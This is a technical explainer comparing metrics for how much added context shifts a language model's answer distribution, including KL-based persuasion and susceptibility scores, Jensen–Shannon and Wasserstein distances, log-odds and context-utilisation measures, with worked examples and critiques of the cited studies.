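They also test how much the persuasion scores vary when they draw a different random sample of contexts. This test would be pointless if the scores were measured against the prior, because the other contexts would not enter the calculation. The written evidence therefore suggests that the scores are measured against the average, although only the code behind the published numbers could settle it.

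The formal definition weights each context by the probability the model assigns to its text, but in their experiments Du and colleagues weight all sampled contexts equally. The average therefore depends on which sentences they assembled, and they acknowledge that their sample may not be representative of all applications.

*Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, switches from one version to the other in the middle of a proof. The proof starts from the mutual information, then replaces the averaged distribution with the model's distribution for the question alone. By the identity above, this replacement adds the shift that the contexts have in common.

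A faster method, called Fisher susceptibility, depends on this step. It calculates how sensitive the answer distribution is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the question inside the model, which takes about a seventieth of the time needed to run the model on 256 contexts. The method assumes that the changes caused by different contexts cancel out on average. If they did, and were small, there would be no common shift, and the two versions would agree. Contexts A and B show why this assumption may fail.

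Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption has no theoretical motivation and rely on experiments to check the method. They compare the fast and slow scores using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered, on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.76 on open questions and 0.47 on yes–no questions. The fast method is therefore a usable guide to which open questions are more susceptible, but a rougher guide for yes–no questions.

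Both reference distributions are valid, but they answer different questions. Comparing with the prior shows how adding a document changed the answer. If a system always adds some document, comparing with the average is more useful because it shows how much the choice of document matters.

### What makes a context persuasive

Du and colleagues took 122 relations from YAGO, a large database of facts. A relation is a type of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and 50 whose names GPT-4 had invented. The entities include the singer Adele, who is real, and "Udo König", who is invented.

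They then wrote 600 one-sentence contexts per relation, with each entity appearing in six of them: two plain statements ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), two assertive ones with the word "definitely", and two negations ("is not"). Each question had two open forms, which ask for the answer, and two closed forms, which ask for a yes or no.

The experiments used six sizes of Pythia, a family of research models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and measured only next-token probabilities. These models are small by later standards and were not trained as chat assistants, so the results are best read as a first demonstration of the score.

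The clearest result is that contexts naming the entity in the question scored significantly higher than contexts about other entities. Depending on the model, this held for 95–100% of the open questions and 83–100% of the closed ones, and the difference grew with model size. A good score should show this difference, since a sentence about Slovenia ought to affect an answer about Slovenia more than a sentence about Peru does.

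Assertive wording made a difference mainly for closed questions, especially in the two medium-sized models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest that the smallest models are poor at using context, while the largest have stronger prior knowledge. They also suggest that the word "definitely" may simply make "Yes" a more likely next word, just as "not" may make "No" more likely. The answer distribution would then have shifted because of a word association rather than the sentence's claim.

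Negations gave the most confusing result. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, their scores differed significantly from those of plain statements for 88% of the closed questions and 74% of the open ones, but negations were more persuasive for some questions and less persuasive for others. The scores alone cannot explain this pattern. "The capital of Slovenia is not Oz" could lower the probability of Oz or raise it by mentioning it, and either change would increase the score.

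### What makes an answer easy to move

Du and colleagues expected contexts to have less influence on questions about real entities, because the models could have learned about those entities in training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 closed ones. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any question, and the gap generally widened with model size. This fits the idea that context has less influence when a model has relevant knowledge from training, although the 6.9-billion-parameter model did not show the expected difference for many of the questions.

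They suggest these occur because the model may not know much about the real entities either. To examine this, they counted how often the entities appear in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. On open questions, the gap between real and invented entities tended to be larger when the real ones were more frequent, with a rank correlation of −0.23. (The sign is negative because they recorded lower susceptibility for real entities as a negative effect.) Closed questions showed no significant trend.

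In a separate analysis, the researchers counted how often an entity and its correct answer occur within 50 words of each other in about a third of the Pile, and compared these counts with the susceptibility score. The correlation was again −0.23. It is weak because frequency mostly seems to limit how high the score can go. Pairs that occur often have low susceptibility, while rare pairs range from low to high. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced these counts with the number of links an entity has in YAGO.

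They also tried the score on two questions from social science. When the model completed a sentence about the relationship between a famous pair, its answers were less susceptible to context for enemies, such as Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, than for friends, such as Holmes and Watson. A researcher who uses a model to label relationships might therefore expect the surrounding text to affect the labels for friends more than those for enemies.

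The other application compared male and female names, using contexts that state gender stereotypes. Male names had the highest susceptibility when the contexts applied stereotypes about women to men. Du and colleagues suggest that such sentences surprise the model more. But if they computed susceptibility as mutual information, the score reflects how differently the sentences affect the answer, so a surprise common to all of them would not raise it.

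Liu and colleagues later repeated parts of the study on 14 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Susceptibility did not fall as models grew. On open questions, it was 0.54 nats for the smallest Pythia model and 0.61 for the largest one they tested, which has about 100 times as many parameters. The earlier finding was about the gap between real and invented entities, so this result does not contradict it. But that gap was now small. Real entities scored slightly but consistently lower than invented ones with the slow method, and about the same with the fast method.

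They also report that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, increases susceptibility. Their averages support this in three of four comparisons. For Llama 2, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.61 on open questions and from 0.07 to 0.23 on closed ones. For Llama 3, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66 on open questions but fell from 0.13 to 0.10 on closed ones.

The phrasing of the question mattered more than any of this. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, susceptibility averaged 0.27 nats for open questions in question-and-answer form and 1.05 nats for unfinished sentences such as "Here Comes the Sun is performed by".

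The mix of contexts also affects what these averages mean. In the Pythia runs, only 8 of the 256 contexts for each question named the entity in that question. If the scores use the averaged distribution, no context can score above ln 256, or 5.5 nats, so those eight can contribute at most 8/256 × 5.5 = 0.17 to the susceptibility score. The largest Pythia model's average susceptibility score was 0.61, so at least 0.44 of that, over 70%, would have to come from contexts about other entities.

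The average therefore mostly reflects how far a model's answer about Slovenia shifts when the prompt states the capital of some other place. It is a poor measure of how readily the model accepts a false claim about Slovenia. A model that repeats the last city mentioned would have a high score. This may also help explain why the gap between real and invented entities was so small.

### Where the score misleads

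Even once the reference distribution is chosen, KL divergence can surprise people who think of it as a distance. The examples here all use the prior as the reference.

The KL-based persuasion score depends on the order of the two distributions. Context A scores 0.904, but the divergence from the prior to A's distribution is 0.421. In this reversed order, Tagalog's 20-fold change has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.40, so most of the total comes from German. For context C, the reversal doubles the score, from 0.071 to 0.144. Context A therefore scores nearly 13 times as high as context C in the original order and about 3 times as high in the reverse.

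The score also has no upper limit, because the starting probability of an answer can be as small as we like. Suppose that Tagalog had started at 0.002 instead of 0.02, with the difference going to German, and that context A led to the same distribution as before. The probability moved would barely change, from 0.38 to 0.40, but the persuasion score would double to 1.81. If Tagalog had started at two in a million, the score would be 4.58, and the probability moved would still be 0.40. If Tagalog had started at exactly 0, the score would be infinite. In theory, softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly 0, but a computer can round a tiny probability down to 0.

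Contexts that leave a model with the same answer distribution can therefore have very different scores. For example, a context that moves the model from the Austrian prior to 0.90 for Tagalog and 0.05 for each of the other two languages scores 3.26 nats. If the model had started at one third for each language, reaching the same distribution would score 0.70 nats. The higher score is reasonable if persuasion means overcoming a strong belief, but not if the aim is to measure how likely the model now is to answer Tagalog.

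Finally, context C has a positive score although it only strengthens the answer the model already favoured. The score is correct as a measure of change, but it isn't evidence that a context moved the model away from its answer. A context that lowered German from 0.90 to 0.828 and raised Tagalog from 0.02 to 0.092 would also score 0.071. That context would make a false answer more than four times as likely, while context C makes the wrong answers a tenth as likely as before. Nguyen and colleagues say they developed a targeted score because this one doesn't show the direction of the shift.

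## How much does the result depend on the distance or scale chosen?

Total variation distance and KL divergence can rank the same contexts differently, and other measures give still other rankings. The table compares several measures on contexts A, B and C and on a rare-answer case, in which a context changes the probabilities of three answers from (0.95, 0.049999, 0.000001) to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The last answer goes from one in a million to one in 20, but only 5 percentage points of probability move.

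| | Probability moved | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Change in entropy | Change in log-probability of the top answer | Same, for the answer that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.38 | 0.904 | 0.128 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +3.00 |
| Context B | 0.35 | 0.452 | 0.087 | +0.39 | −0.49 | +1.68 |
| Context C | 0.09 | 0.071 | 0.022 | −0.31 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Rare answer | 0.05 | 0.492 | 0.018 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +10.82 |

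All columns except "Probability moved" are in nats, and KL is the persuasion score measured against the prior.

The rare-answer case moves the least probability, yet its KL divergence is higher than that of context B, which moves seven times as much. One term, 0.05 × ln 50,000, or 0.54, dominates the total. If the rare answer had started at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the same 5 percentage points would have moved, but the KL divergence would have been 0.26 instead of 0.49. Someone who sampled a few hundred answers without the context would probably see no difference between those two starting points.

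Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what the answers are. Suppose they are actions that a program can take, and the rare one deletes the user's files. A rise from one in a million to one in 20 is a serious change, but a total variation distance of 0.05 makes it look minor. If the rare answer is just another harmless mistake, 0.05 is a fair measure of the change, since it means 5 more mistakes in every 100 answers.

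Context C changes entropy by −0.31 nats and context B by +0.39, although B moved about four times as much probability. Entropy changes quickly when a distribution is close to certainty. The change can also be positive or negative, so averaging over many contexts can cancel the effects of those that make a model more certain and those that make it less certain.

A change in log-probability describes only one answer, so the result depends on which answer the researcher chooses to track. Contexts A and B change the log-probability of "German" by the same amount, but they have different effects on the answers that replace it.

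### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much probability can move for a given KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the KL divergence between two answer distributions is 0.02 nats, in either order, at most 0.10 of the probability has moved. A very low persuasion score, measured against the prior, therefore guarantees that sampled answers have barely changed.

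A high score does not guarantee a large shift, because the inequality sets only an upper limit. In the rare-answer case, that limit is 0.50, ten times the true shift. For context B, the limit is 0.48 and the true shift is 0.35. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so the inequality gives no information.

The limit is nearly exact when two answers start out equally likely and the shift is small. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from one to the other, from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.45), gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. In the rare-answer case, a shift of the same size gives a KL divergence almost 100 times as large.

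### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence uses KL divergence but compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS = ½ KL(with context ‖ average) + ½ KL(without context ‖ average)

For context A, the average of the two distributions is (0.725, 0.065, 0.21). Their KL divergences from this average are 0.093 and 0.164, and half the sum is 0.128. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the result.

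The divergence can be at most ln 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches when the two distributions have no answer in common. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite even if an answer's initial probability is 0. A persuasion score measured against the average of two contexts has the same ln 2 limit.

Lowering Tagalog's starting probability from 0.02 to 0.000002 raised context A's persuasion score to 4.58, but it raises the context's Jensen–Shannon divergence only from 0.128 to 0.164.

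It also stays within fixed limits on both sides for a given total variation distance:

TV² / 2 ≤ JS ≤ TV × ln 2

In the rare-answer case, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.035, however unlikely the answer was at the start. The drawback is that the divergence barely reflects large relative changes in the probability of rare answers. If the rare answer starts at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the divergence falls only from 0.018 to 0.017.

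The divergence also equals the susceptibility score for a set of two equally likely contexts, one of which is empty. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model receives context A, and an observer sees only the answer. One answer gives the observer 0.128 nats of information on average, about 19% of the 0.69 nats needed to know how the coin landed.

Some studies use Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure persuasion. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), "convincer" models wrote arguments about propagandistic statements for "skeptic" models, which played human characters as stand-ins for a human audience. The score was the divergence between a skeptic's belief distributions before and after the argument.

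The divergence measures how much a skeptic's beliefs changed, but not whether they moved toward the argument's conclusion. If a skeptic starts at 50% agreement, a rise to 70% and a fall to 30% both give a divergence of 0.021. A model whose arguments regularly backfired could therefore rank as highly persuasive unless the researcher also checked the direction of the change.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of celebrating Kwanzaa, affect film recommendations. They paired each conversation containing hints with a neutral one on the same topics, and measured the divergence between the model's next-token distributions at the start of its reply. They preferred Jensen–Shannon to KL because the first token of a film title can be likely after one conversation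 and almost impossible after the other.

In the high-divergence conversations inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the divergence, although the models' vocabularies contain between 33,000 and 152,000 tokens. These tokens were mostly the beginnings of titles associated with the group in question, not common words such as "the". The score in those conversations therefore reflected a change in the recommendations rather than thousands of tiny fluctuations, but this might not hold for conversations with a weaker effect.

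The same study also tested whether the choice of distance mattered. The researchers wanted to know which of a model's layers, its successive stages of processing, carry the effect of the hints. They copied a layer's internal state from the run with hints into the neutral run and calculated how much of the divergence this removed:

share recovered = 1 − JS(patched, with hints) / JS(neutral, with hints)

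If the original divergence is 0.128 and copying one layer leaves 0.03, that layer recovers about 77% of the effect. (In practice, they add 0.005 to the denominator to keep very small divergences from distorting the result, and they leave out the 40% of conversations with the smallest divergences.)

Using total variation distance or a symmetric version of KL divergence instead left seven to nine of the top ten layers the same. Llama-3-8B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers, so two random selections of ten would share only about three. The choice of distance made little difference to this ranking. The ratio probably helps keep the ranking stable, because it compares distances within the same conversation, where all the layers share the same starting distribution. Rankings can be less stable across questions whose answers start at different probabilities, as in contexts A and B and the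 rare-answer case.

### The same gain from different starting points

Under context A, the probability of Tagalog rises from 0.02 to 0.40. Suppose another context raises an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Both increases are 38 percentage points, but it isn't obvious that the two contexts were equally influential.

One alternative to counting points is the change in log-odds. An answer's log-odds are ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is its probability and 1 − *p* is the combined probability of all the other answers. Another alternative is to divide the gain by the most that the answer could have gained. Tagalog gained 0.38 out of a possible 0.98, so its score is 0.38/0.98, or 0.39.

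Each scale implies something different about what an equally strong context would do to an answer with another starting probability. The last two columns of the table take context A's effect on Tagalog as the standard and apply the same effect to answers that start at 0.50 and 0.90:

| Scale | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.88 | Same effect from 0.50 | Same effect from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.88 | impossible |
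| Change in log-probability | 3.00 | 0.57 | impossible | impossible |
| Change in log-odds | 3.49 | 1.99 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Share of the room left | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Measuring the shift in percentage points assumes that an equally strong context adds the same amount of probability whatever the answer's starting probability. This can't hold for likely answers, because their probability would exceed 1. Log-probability has the same problem, since an answer that starts at 0.50 can't become 20 times as likely.

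Log-odds avoid this, and they can be naturally interpreted as strength of evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if the answer were true than if it were false. Taking logs turns this multiplication into addition, so the same evidence always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

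Context A raises the odds of Tagalog from 1:49 to 2:3, a factor of about 33. To make the same change, a reasoner who followed Bayes' rule would need evidence about 33 times as likely if Tagalog were the official language as if it were not. The rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.88 would require a factor of only about 7. By this measure, context A had the stronger influence.

This describes how the model responded, not how good the evidence was. Context A only asserts that the language is Tagalog, and a language model is not guaranteed to update its answers by Bayes' rule. It may follow an assertion almost completely on one question and ignore it on another. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *JevOut* that even high initial confidence did not prevent answers from flipping.

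Log-odds also stretch the scale near 0 and 1. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.30 to the log-odds, and a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31, though both would be hard to notice in a chatbot's answers. Context C, which confirms German, raises its log-odds by 2.40, while context A, which contradicts it, lowers them by 2.00. Context C therefore has the larger effect on this scale, even though it moves the probability of German by 9 percentage points and context A moves it by 35.

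Dividing the rise in an answer's probability by the room left (one minus the starting probability) treats contexts as equally strong if they remove the same share of that room. This favours answers that were already likely, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.88 scores almost twice as high as the rise from 0.02 to 0.40, although both are rises of 0.38. The scale is reasonable for measuring how close a context came to its maximum possible effect, but it doesn't add anything to the score for overcoming a strong prior.

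A researcher could test these assumptions by putting the same kind of statement before questions with different starting probabilities and seeing which scale gives the steadiest result. If the statements raised the probability of an answer from 0.02 to 0.40 on one question and from 0.50 to 0.69 on another, the share of the room left would describe their effect better than log-odds would.

### Scores based on log-probability

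Research on machine translation had a log-probability measure before the persuasion score existed. Translators often need the previous sentences. In "It was closed for the season", for example, the German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. Fernandes and colleagues proposed conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI, in 2021 to measure how much such context helps. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, give the formula for a sentence *x*, its translation *y* and a context *C*:

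CXMI = H(*y* | *x*) − H(*y* | *x*, *C*)

They describe each H as the model's entropy, but they also explain that a positive CXMI means the context raised the probabilities of the output tokens. That is only true if H is a cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to a particular translation. Ordinary entropy would also fall if the context made the model more certain of a wrong translation.

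If German is the correct answer, a question with context A or B contributes −0.49 to the CXMI, and one with context C contributes +0.10. A dataset's CXMI is the average of these contributions over all its examples.

Mohammed and Niculae gave translation models either the five preceding sentences or a similar number of random tokens as context. One model, which processed the context separately from the sentence, had the best score on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, for both language pairs. But it performed about equally well with random tokens, and its CXMI values were low or negative, so its good translations probably didn't come from using the context.

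The researchers relied mainly on the sign of the CXMI. They considered its size unsuitable for comparing the models because the models had different numbers of parameters, which affects the probabilities they learn. The formula does not adjust for such differences or for how likely the translation was without the context.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, apply the same idea to individual questions. Their contextual log-likelihood gain is the log-probability of the correct answer with the context minus its log-probability without it. For an answer of several tokens, they add up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

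gain = Σ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens, question, context) − Σ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens, question)

Summing the gain in log probability over an answer's tokens gives longer answers more weight. If a context doubles the probability of every token, the sum is 0.69 for a one-token answer and 2.08 for a three-token answer. This is correct for the answer as a whole, since the three-token answer becomes eight times as likely. To compare contexts in their experiments, Liu and colleagues average over the tokens instead, which gives 0.69 for both answers.

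The contextual relative utility is the difference between two contexts' gains. The prior cancels, so calculating this difference doesn't require running the model without context. For example, the utility of context C relative to context A is ln(0.99/0.55), or 0.59, whatever probability German had without context.

The gain is well suited to testing whether a retrieved document helps a model answer correctly, but it requires a known correct answer and doesn't show which wrong answers become more likely. A context that shifts probability from the correct answer to one wrong answer can have the same gain as a context that spreads that probability over many wrong answers.

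### Scores based on the room left

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) criticises both whole-distribution scores and raw logit differences. It argues that whole-distribution scores, such as that of Du and colleagues, may reflect changes that have nothing to do with what the context says. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure whether a model used its evidence, but a researcher looking for unwanted side effects would want to include those changes.

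They object to differences in raw logits because these are not normalised, do not take account of the desired change, and make comparisons difficult. The first problem follows from how softmax works. Adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability the same, yet someone who tracks one token's logit would record an increase of 1. (The gap between two tokens' logits doesn't have this problem, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.)

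Their alternative, accumulated context usage, is for fact-checking tasks in which a model receives a claim and answers True, False or None. They compare the probability of each answer with and without a piece of evidence, and scale the change as follows:

- If the probability rises, they divide the change by 1 minus the starting probability, which is the room left.
- If it falls, they divide the change by the starting probability.

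They keep the sign for the answer the evidence supports, reverse it for the other two, and average the three results. A positive score means the answers moved toward the evidence overall.

The stated range is −1 to 1, but a score of −1 is impossible because both unsupported answers would have to become certain at once. The lowest possible score is −2/3, so positive and negative scores are not quite on the same scale.

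In *CUB*, their later benchmark, Hagström and colleagues use the same scaling for a single answer and call the result continuous context utilisation. As with the binary score, they follow the answer that the context promotes if it is relevant, and the model's original top answer if it is not. The table applies both scores to the Austrian contexts, with the three languages taking the place of True, False and None:

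| | Promoted answer | Points gained | Change in log-odds | Continuous context utilisation | Accumulated context usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | Tagalog | 0.38 | 3.49 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Context B | Hungarian | 0.35 | 2.16 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Context C | German | 0.09 | 2.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Context C moves the least probability but scores by far the highest on both measures, because it removes 90% of the remaining doubt about German. Context B scores lower than A on accumulated context usage mainly because it leaves Tagalog unchanged. This measure is an average that weights all three answers equally, however unlikely they are, so Hungarian's drop from 0.08 to 0.05 adds about as much to context A's score as Tagalog's rise from 0.02 to 0.40.

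The starting point has the same effect in real models. *CUB* includes an example in which Qwen 2.5 7B judges the claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. Evidence that the vaccine helps prevent infection raises the probability of False from 0.83 to 0.93, which gives a continuous score of 0.62. A second passage discusses the vaccine without directly addressing the claim, so the expected answer is None. The probability of None rises to 0.25 from about 0.16, a starting value inferred from the reported score. This gain is also roughly 10 percentage points, but the score is only 0.11.

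The score still depends on the starting probability, even though the 2024 study divided by the room left for the probability to rise in order to reduce that dependence. If a context brings an answer to 0.93, the score is 0.85 when the answer started at 0.52 but only 0.30 when it started at 0.90. This may have affected the fine-tuned Qwen models with unusually low continuous scores.

Differences in average scores between CounterFact and DRUID also partly reflect the model's original answers. In the 2024 study, Llama 3.1 8B's original answer conflicted with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact but only 58% of that in DRUID, whose evidence comes from real web searches. When evidence agrees with the original answer, even a small rise in probability can produce a high score, as it does for context C.

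Because the score treats rises and falls differently, opposite changes also don't cancel out. A rise from 0.02 to 0.40 scores 0.39, but the return to 0.02 scores −0.95. On the log-odds scale, the two changes are +3.49 and −3.49. Small falls in the probability of unlikely answers can also get large negative scores. In another example from *CUB*, an irrelevant table lowers the probability of a fine-tuned model's top answer from 0.07 to 0.03, which scores −0.50.

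For irrelevant contexts, it's also unclear why the benchmark treats a higher continuous score as better. A model scores 0 if it completely ignores an irrelevant sentence, but above 0 if the sentence makes it more certain of its original answer, even though the sentence gave it no reason to be more certain.

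## How can a score show which answer the context pushes toward?

Neither the total variation distance nor the KL divergence shows that context A favours Tagalog and context B favours Hungarian. To find the direction, a researcher can choose an answer in advance and measure whether the context brings the model closer to it. The targeted persuasion score (TPS) of Nguyen and colleagues does this using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both how much probability moves and how far apart the answers are.

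### The cheapest way to move probability

The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains the idea with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds some raw material, each factory needs a certain amount, and a transport company charges a fixed price per unit for each route. The operator wants the shipping plan with the lowest total price. With answer distributions, the first distribution gives the stock at each answer, the second gives the amount needed there, and the researcher sets the cost of each route. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

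W = lowest possible Σ (probability sent from answer *x* to answer *y*) × cost(*x*, *y*)

Suppose any two different answers are a distance of 1 apart. The smallest change that turns the prior into context A's distribution moves 0.35 of the probability from German to Tagalog and 0.03 from Hungarian to Tagalog. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount by the distance it moves and adds the results, which gives 0.38, the same as the total variation distance. The two measures are equal whenever all different answers are a distance of 1 apart.

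Other costs are useful when the answers have an order. Suppose a model rates a film from 0 to 9. One context moves 0.30 of the probability from a rating of 3 to a rating of 4, and another moves 0.30 from 3 to 9. The total variation distance is 0.30 in both cases because it ignores the order. If the cost is the difference between two ratings divided by 9, the Wasserstein distances are 0.03 and 0.20. Jensen–Shannon divergence also ignores the order, so *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how a prompt's wording changes a model's answers to personality questionnaires.

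On an ordered scale, the distance can be computed without searching for the plan with the least total movement of probability. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it on a 1–10 scale from cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability of each rating or anything lower. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative probabilities at each rating, divided by 9, the largest possible sum. In the second film example, moving 0.30 from 3 to 9 lowers the cumulative probability by 0.30 at each of the six ratings from 3 to 8, so the distance is 6 × 0.30 / 9 = 0.20.

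This choice can change how well a model appears to match people. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares human answers with a model's answer distributions, obtained in several ways. One method puts most of the probability on a single option, usually next to the most popular human answer. This counts as a miss under total variation distance but as close under Wasserstein distance, so the method did better when the researchers switched to Wasserstein.

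The Wasserstein distance still has no sign, so it doesn't show which way the answers moved. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses it to compare a model's moral judgments on a seven-point scale before and after a cue. A model gets the same distance of 2 points whether it moves from 4 to 6 or from 4 to 2.

### Distance to a target

Nguyen and colleagues get a direction by measuring two distances to a target distribution, which the researcher chooses:

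TPS = W(prior, target) − W(context-conditional, target)

The score is positive if the context brings the model closer to the target and negative if it takes the model further away. The target usually has all its probability on one answer. There is then only one possible shipping plan, because everything has to go to that answer. The distance is simply the average cost of getting from the model's answers to the target, and the score is a difference between two averages:

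TPS = Σ [ *p*(answer without context) − *p*(answer with context) ] × cost(answer, target)

In the simplest version, BasicTPS, every answer except the target costs 1. The distance to the target is then 1 minus the target's probability, and the score is the change in that probability. The table gives the BasicTPS of each Austrian context for each possible target:

| | Toward German | Toward Hungarian | Toward Tagalog |
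|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | −0.35 | −0.03 | +0.38 |
| Context B | −0.35 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Context C | +0.09 | −0.072 | −0.018 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare BasicTPS with the persuasion score on a question with four equally likely answers. BasicTPS is 0.75 for a context that moves all the probability to the target answer and −0.25 for one that moves it all to a different answer. The persuasion score, measured against the prior, is 1.39 nats for both.

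Each row of the table adds up to zero, because any probability that one answer gains comes from the others. Every context that changes the distribution therefore has a positive score toward at least one answer, so the researcher has to choose the target before seeing the results. For example, one context in the first section states that reference books disagree about Austria's language. It names no language, but it raises the probability of Tagalog from 0.02 to 0.18. A researcher who looked for the biggest gain afterwards could report that the context persuaded the model toward Tagalog by 0.16.

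The cost formula for BasicTPS is misprinted in both the preprint and the published EMNLP 2025 version. In words, Nguyen and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to moving probability from a non-target answer to the target, and 0 to all other moves. The formula instead assigns 1 to moving probability from the target to another answer. Since every move in the calculation ends at the target, the printed formula would make every distance, and so every score, zero. This looks like a slip in the notation, because the stated range of −1 to 1 and the worked example both fit the description in words.

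The corrected cost is still asymmetric, because moving probability away from the target has zero cost. According to *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026), the minimum total cost is a distance between distributions if the cost is a distance between answers, and a distance must be the same in both directions. Setting the cost to 1 between any two different answers fixes this and leaves the scores unchanged. It also guarantees that BasicTPS never exceeds the total variation distance between the prior and the context-conditional distribution. Comparing the two shows how much of a shift went toward the target. For Tagalog, this was all of context A's shift of 0.38 and none of context B's shift of 0.35.

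### Ratings and refusals

For film ratings, Nguyen and colleagues set the cost to the difference between two ratings divided by 9. If the target is 9 and the model puts all its probability on the ten ratings, the score simplifies to

TPS toward 9 = (mean rating with context − mean rating without context) / 9

A context that raises the mean rating from 4.2 to 6.0 scores +0.20. The score depends only on the change in the mean, so if a model puts all its probability on 5 and a context splits it evenly between 1 and 9, the score is 0, even though the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.44.

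The simplification fails if some of the probability is off the scale, as when a model might begin its reply with "Sorry" instead of a number. Nguyen and colleagues group all such replies into a single off-scale answer, and their formula sets the distance between it and any rating to 0. An off-scale reply therefore counts as having reached the target. If a model is certain to answer 0 without the context, and the context makes it refuse to give a rating, the score toward 9 is +1, the same as if the rating had risen to 9.

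A refusal also counts as movement toward 0. Suppose a film has a mean rating of 4.5, and a context makes the model refuse 40% of the time without changing the relative probabilities of the ratings. The average distances to 9 and to 0 both fall from 0.5 to 0.3, so the context scores +0.20 toward each end of the scale.

The published version kept this rule. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much probability their models put on off-scale replies, so it is hard to know whether the rule affected their results. A safer method is to rescale the probabilities of the ten ratings so they add up to 1, compute the score from those, and report the off-scale probability separately.

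### Answers with similar meanings

Most answers have no natural order, so Nguyen and colleagues also propose a cost based on meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Answers with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

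With embedding distances, a context can get a positive score toward an answer without changing that answer's probability. Suppose an embedding model places German at a distance of 0.5 from Tagalog and Hungarian at 0.4. Context B moves 0.35 of the probability from German to Hungarian, so its score toward Tagalog is 0.35 × (0.5 − 0.4), or +0.035. This would be sensible for translations, where a nearly correct answer is better than nonsense, but for a question about an official language, it gives credit for replacing one wrong answer with another.

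Nguyen and colleagues tested the semantic version with the same task as in the "run" example, using 100 words with four definitions each. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each of the 400 senses. The prompts that included a sentence also told the model being tested to base its choice on that sentence, so the scores include the effect of that instruction. The score toward the intended sense was significantly above zero for all but 31 of the 400 senses (7.75%).

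Many of the failures seem to be senses that already had a high probability without the context. Sentences about doctors as medical practitioners raised the probability of that sense by only 0.002 on average, while sentences for the other three senses of "doctor" raised theirs by 0.928, 0.995 and 1.000. Since a probability can't exceed 1, those three senses started at no more than 0.072, 0.005 and 0.000, or about 0.08 in total. The medical sense must therefore have started at about 0.92 or higher, if the four options held all the probability.

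In some failures, the context pushed away from the answer it was meant to support. For example, the sense of "so" meaning "in the way indicated" started at 0.96 or higher, but the sentences written to support it lowered it by 0.184 on average.

Nguyen and colleagues report that scores toward the unintended senses were always significantly below zero. Under BasicTPS, this can't be true of each unintended sense separately unless the model put probability outside the four options. If the intended sense of "so" lost 0.184, other answers must have gained that amount. The test probably combined several senses or sets of sentences.

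They also report a rank correlation of −0.96 between the semantic distance of two senses and the difference between their BasicTPS and the semantic score. This follows largely from the formula. The model puts 93% of its probability on the running sense of "run" before it sees a sentence, so nearly all the probability that reaches another sense comes from there. The semantic score is then roughly BasicTPS × distance, and

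BasicTPS − semantic score ≈ BasicTPS × (1 − distance)

The difference shrinks as the distance grows, whatever distances the embedding model assigns. Even random distances would give a strong negative correlation if the sentences moved similar amounts of probability. The result therefore confirms that the score uses the distances, but does not show whether they reflect meaning.

The appendix gives reason to doubt that they always do. In each of these cases, the sentences raised the intended sense's probability by more than 0.8:

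| Word | Intended sense | BasicTPS | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tape | strip for measuring lengths | 0.987 | −0.004 |
| doctor | holder of a PhD | 1.000 | 0.012 |
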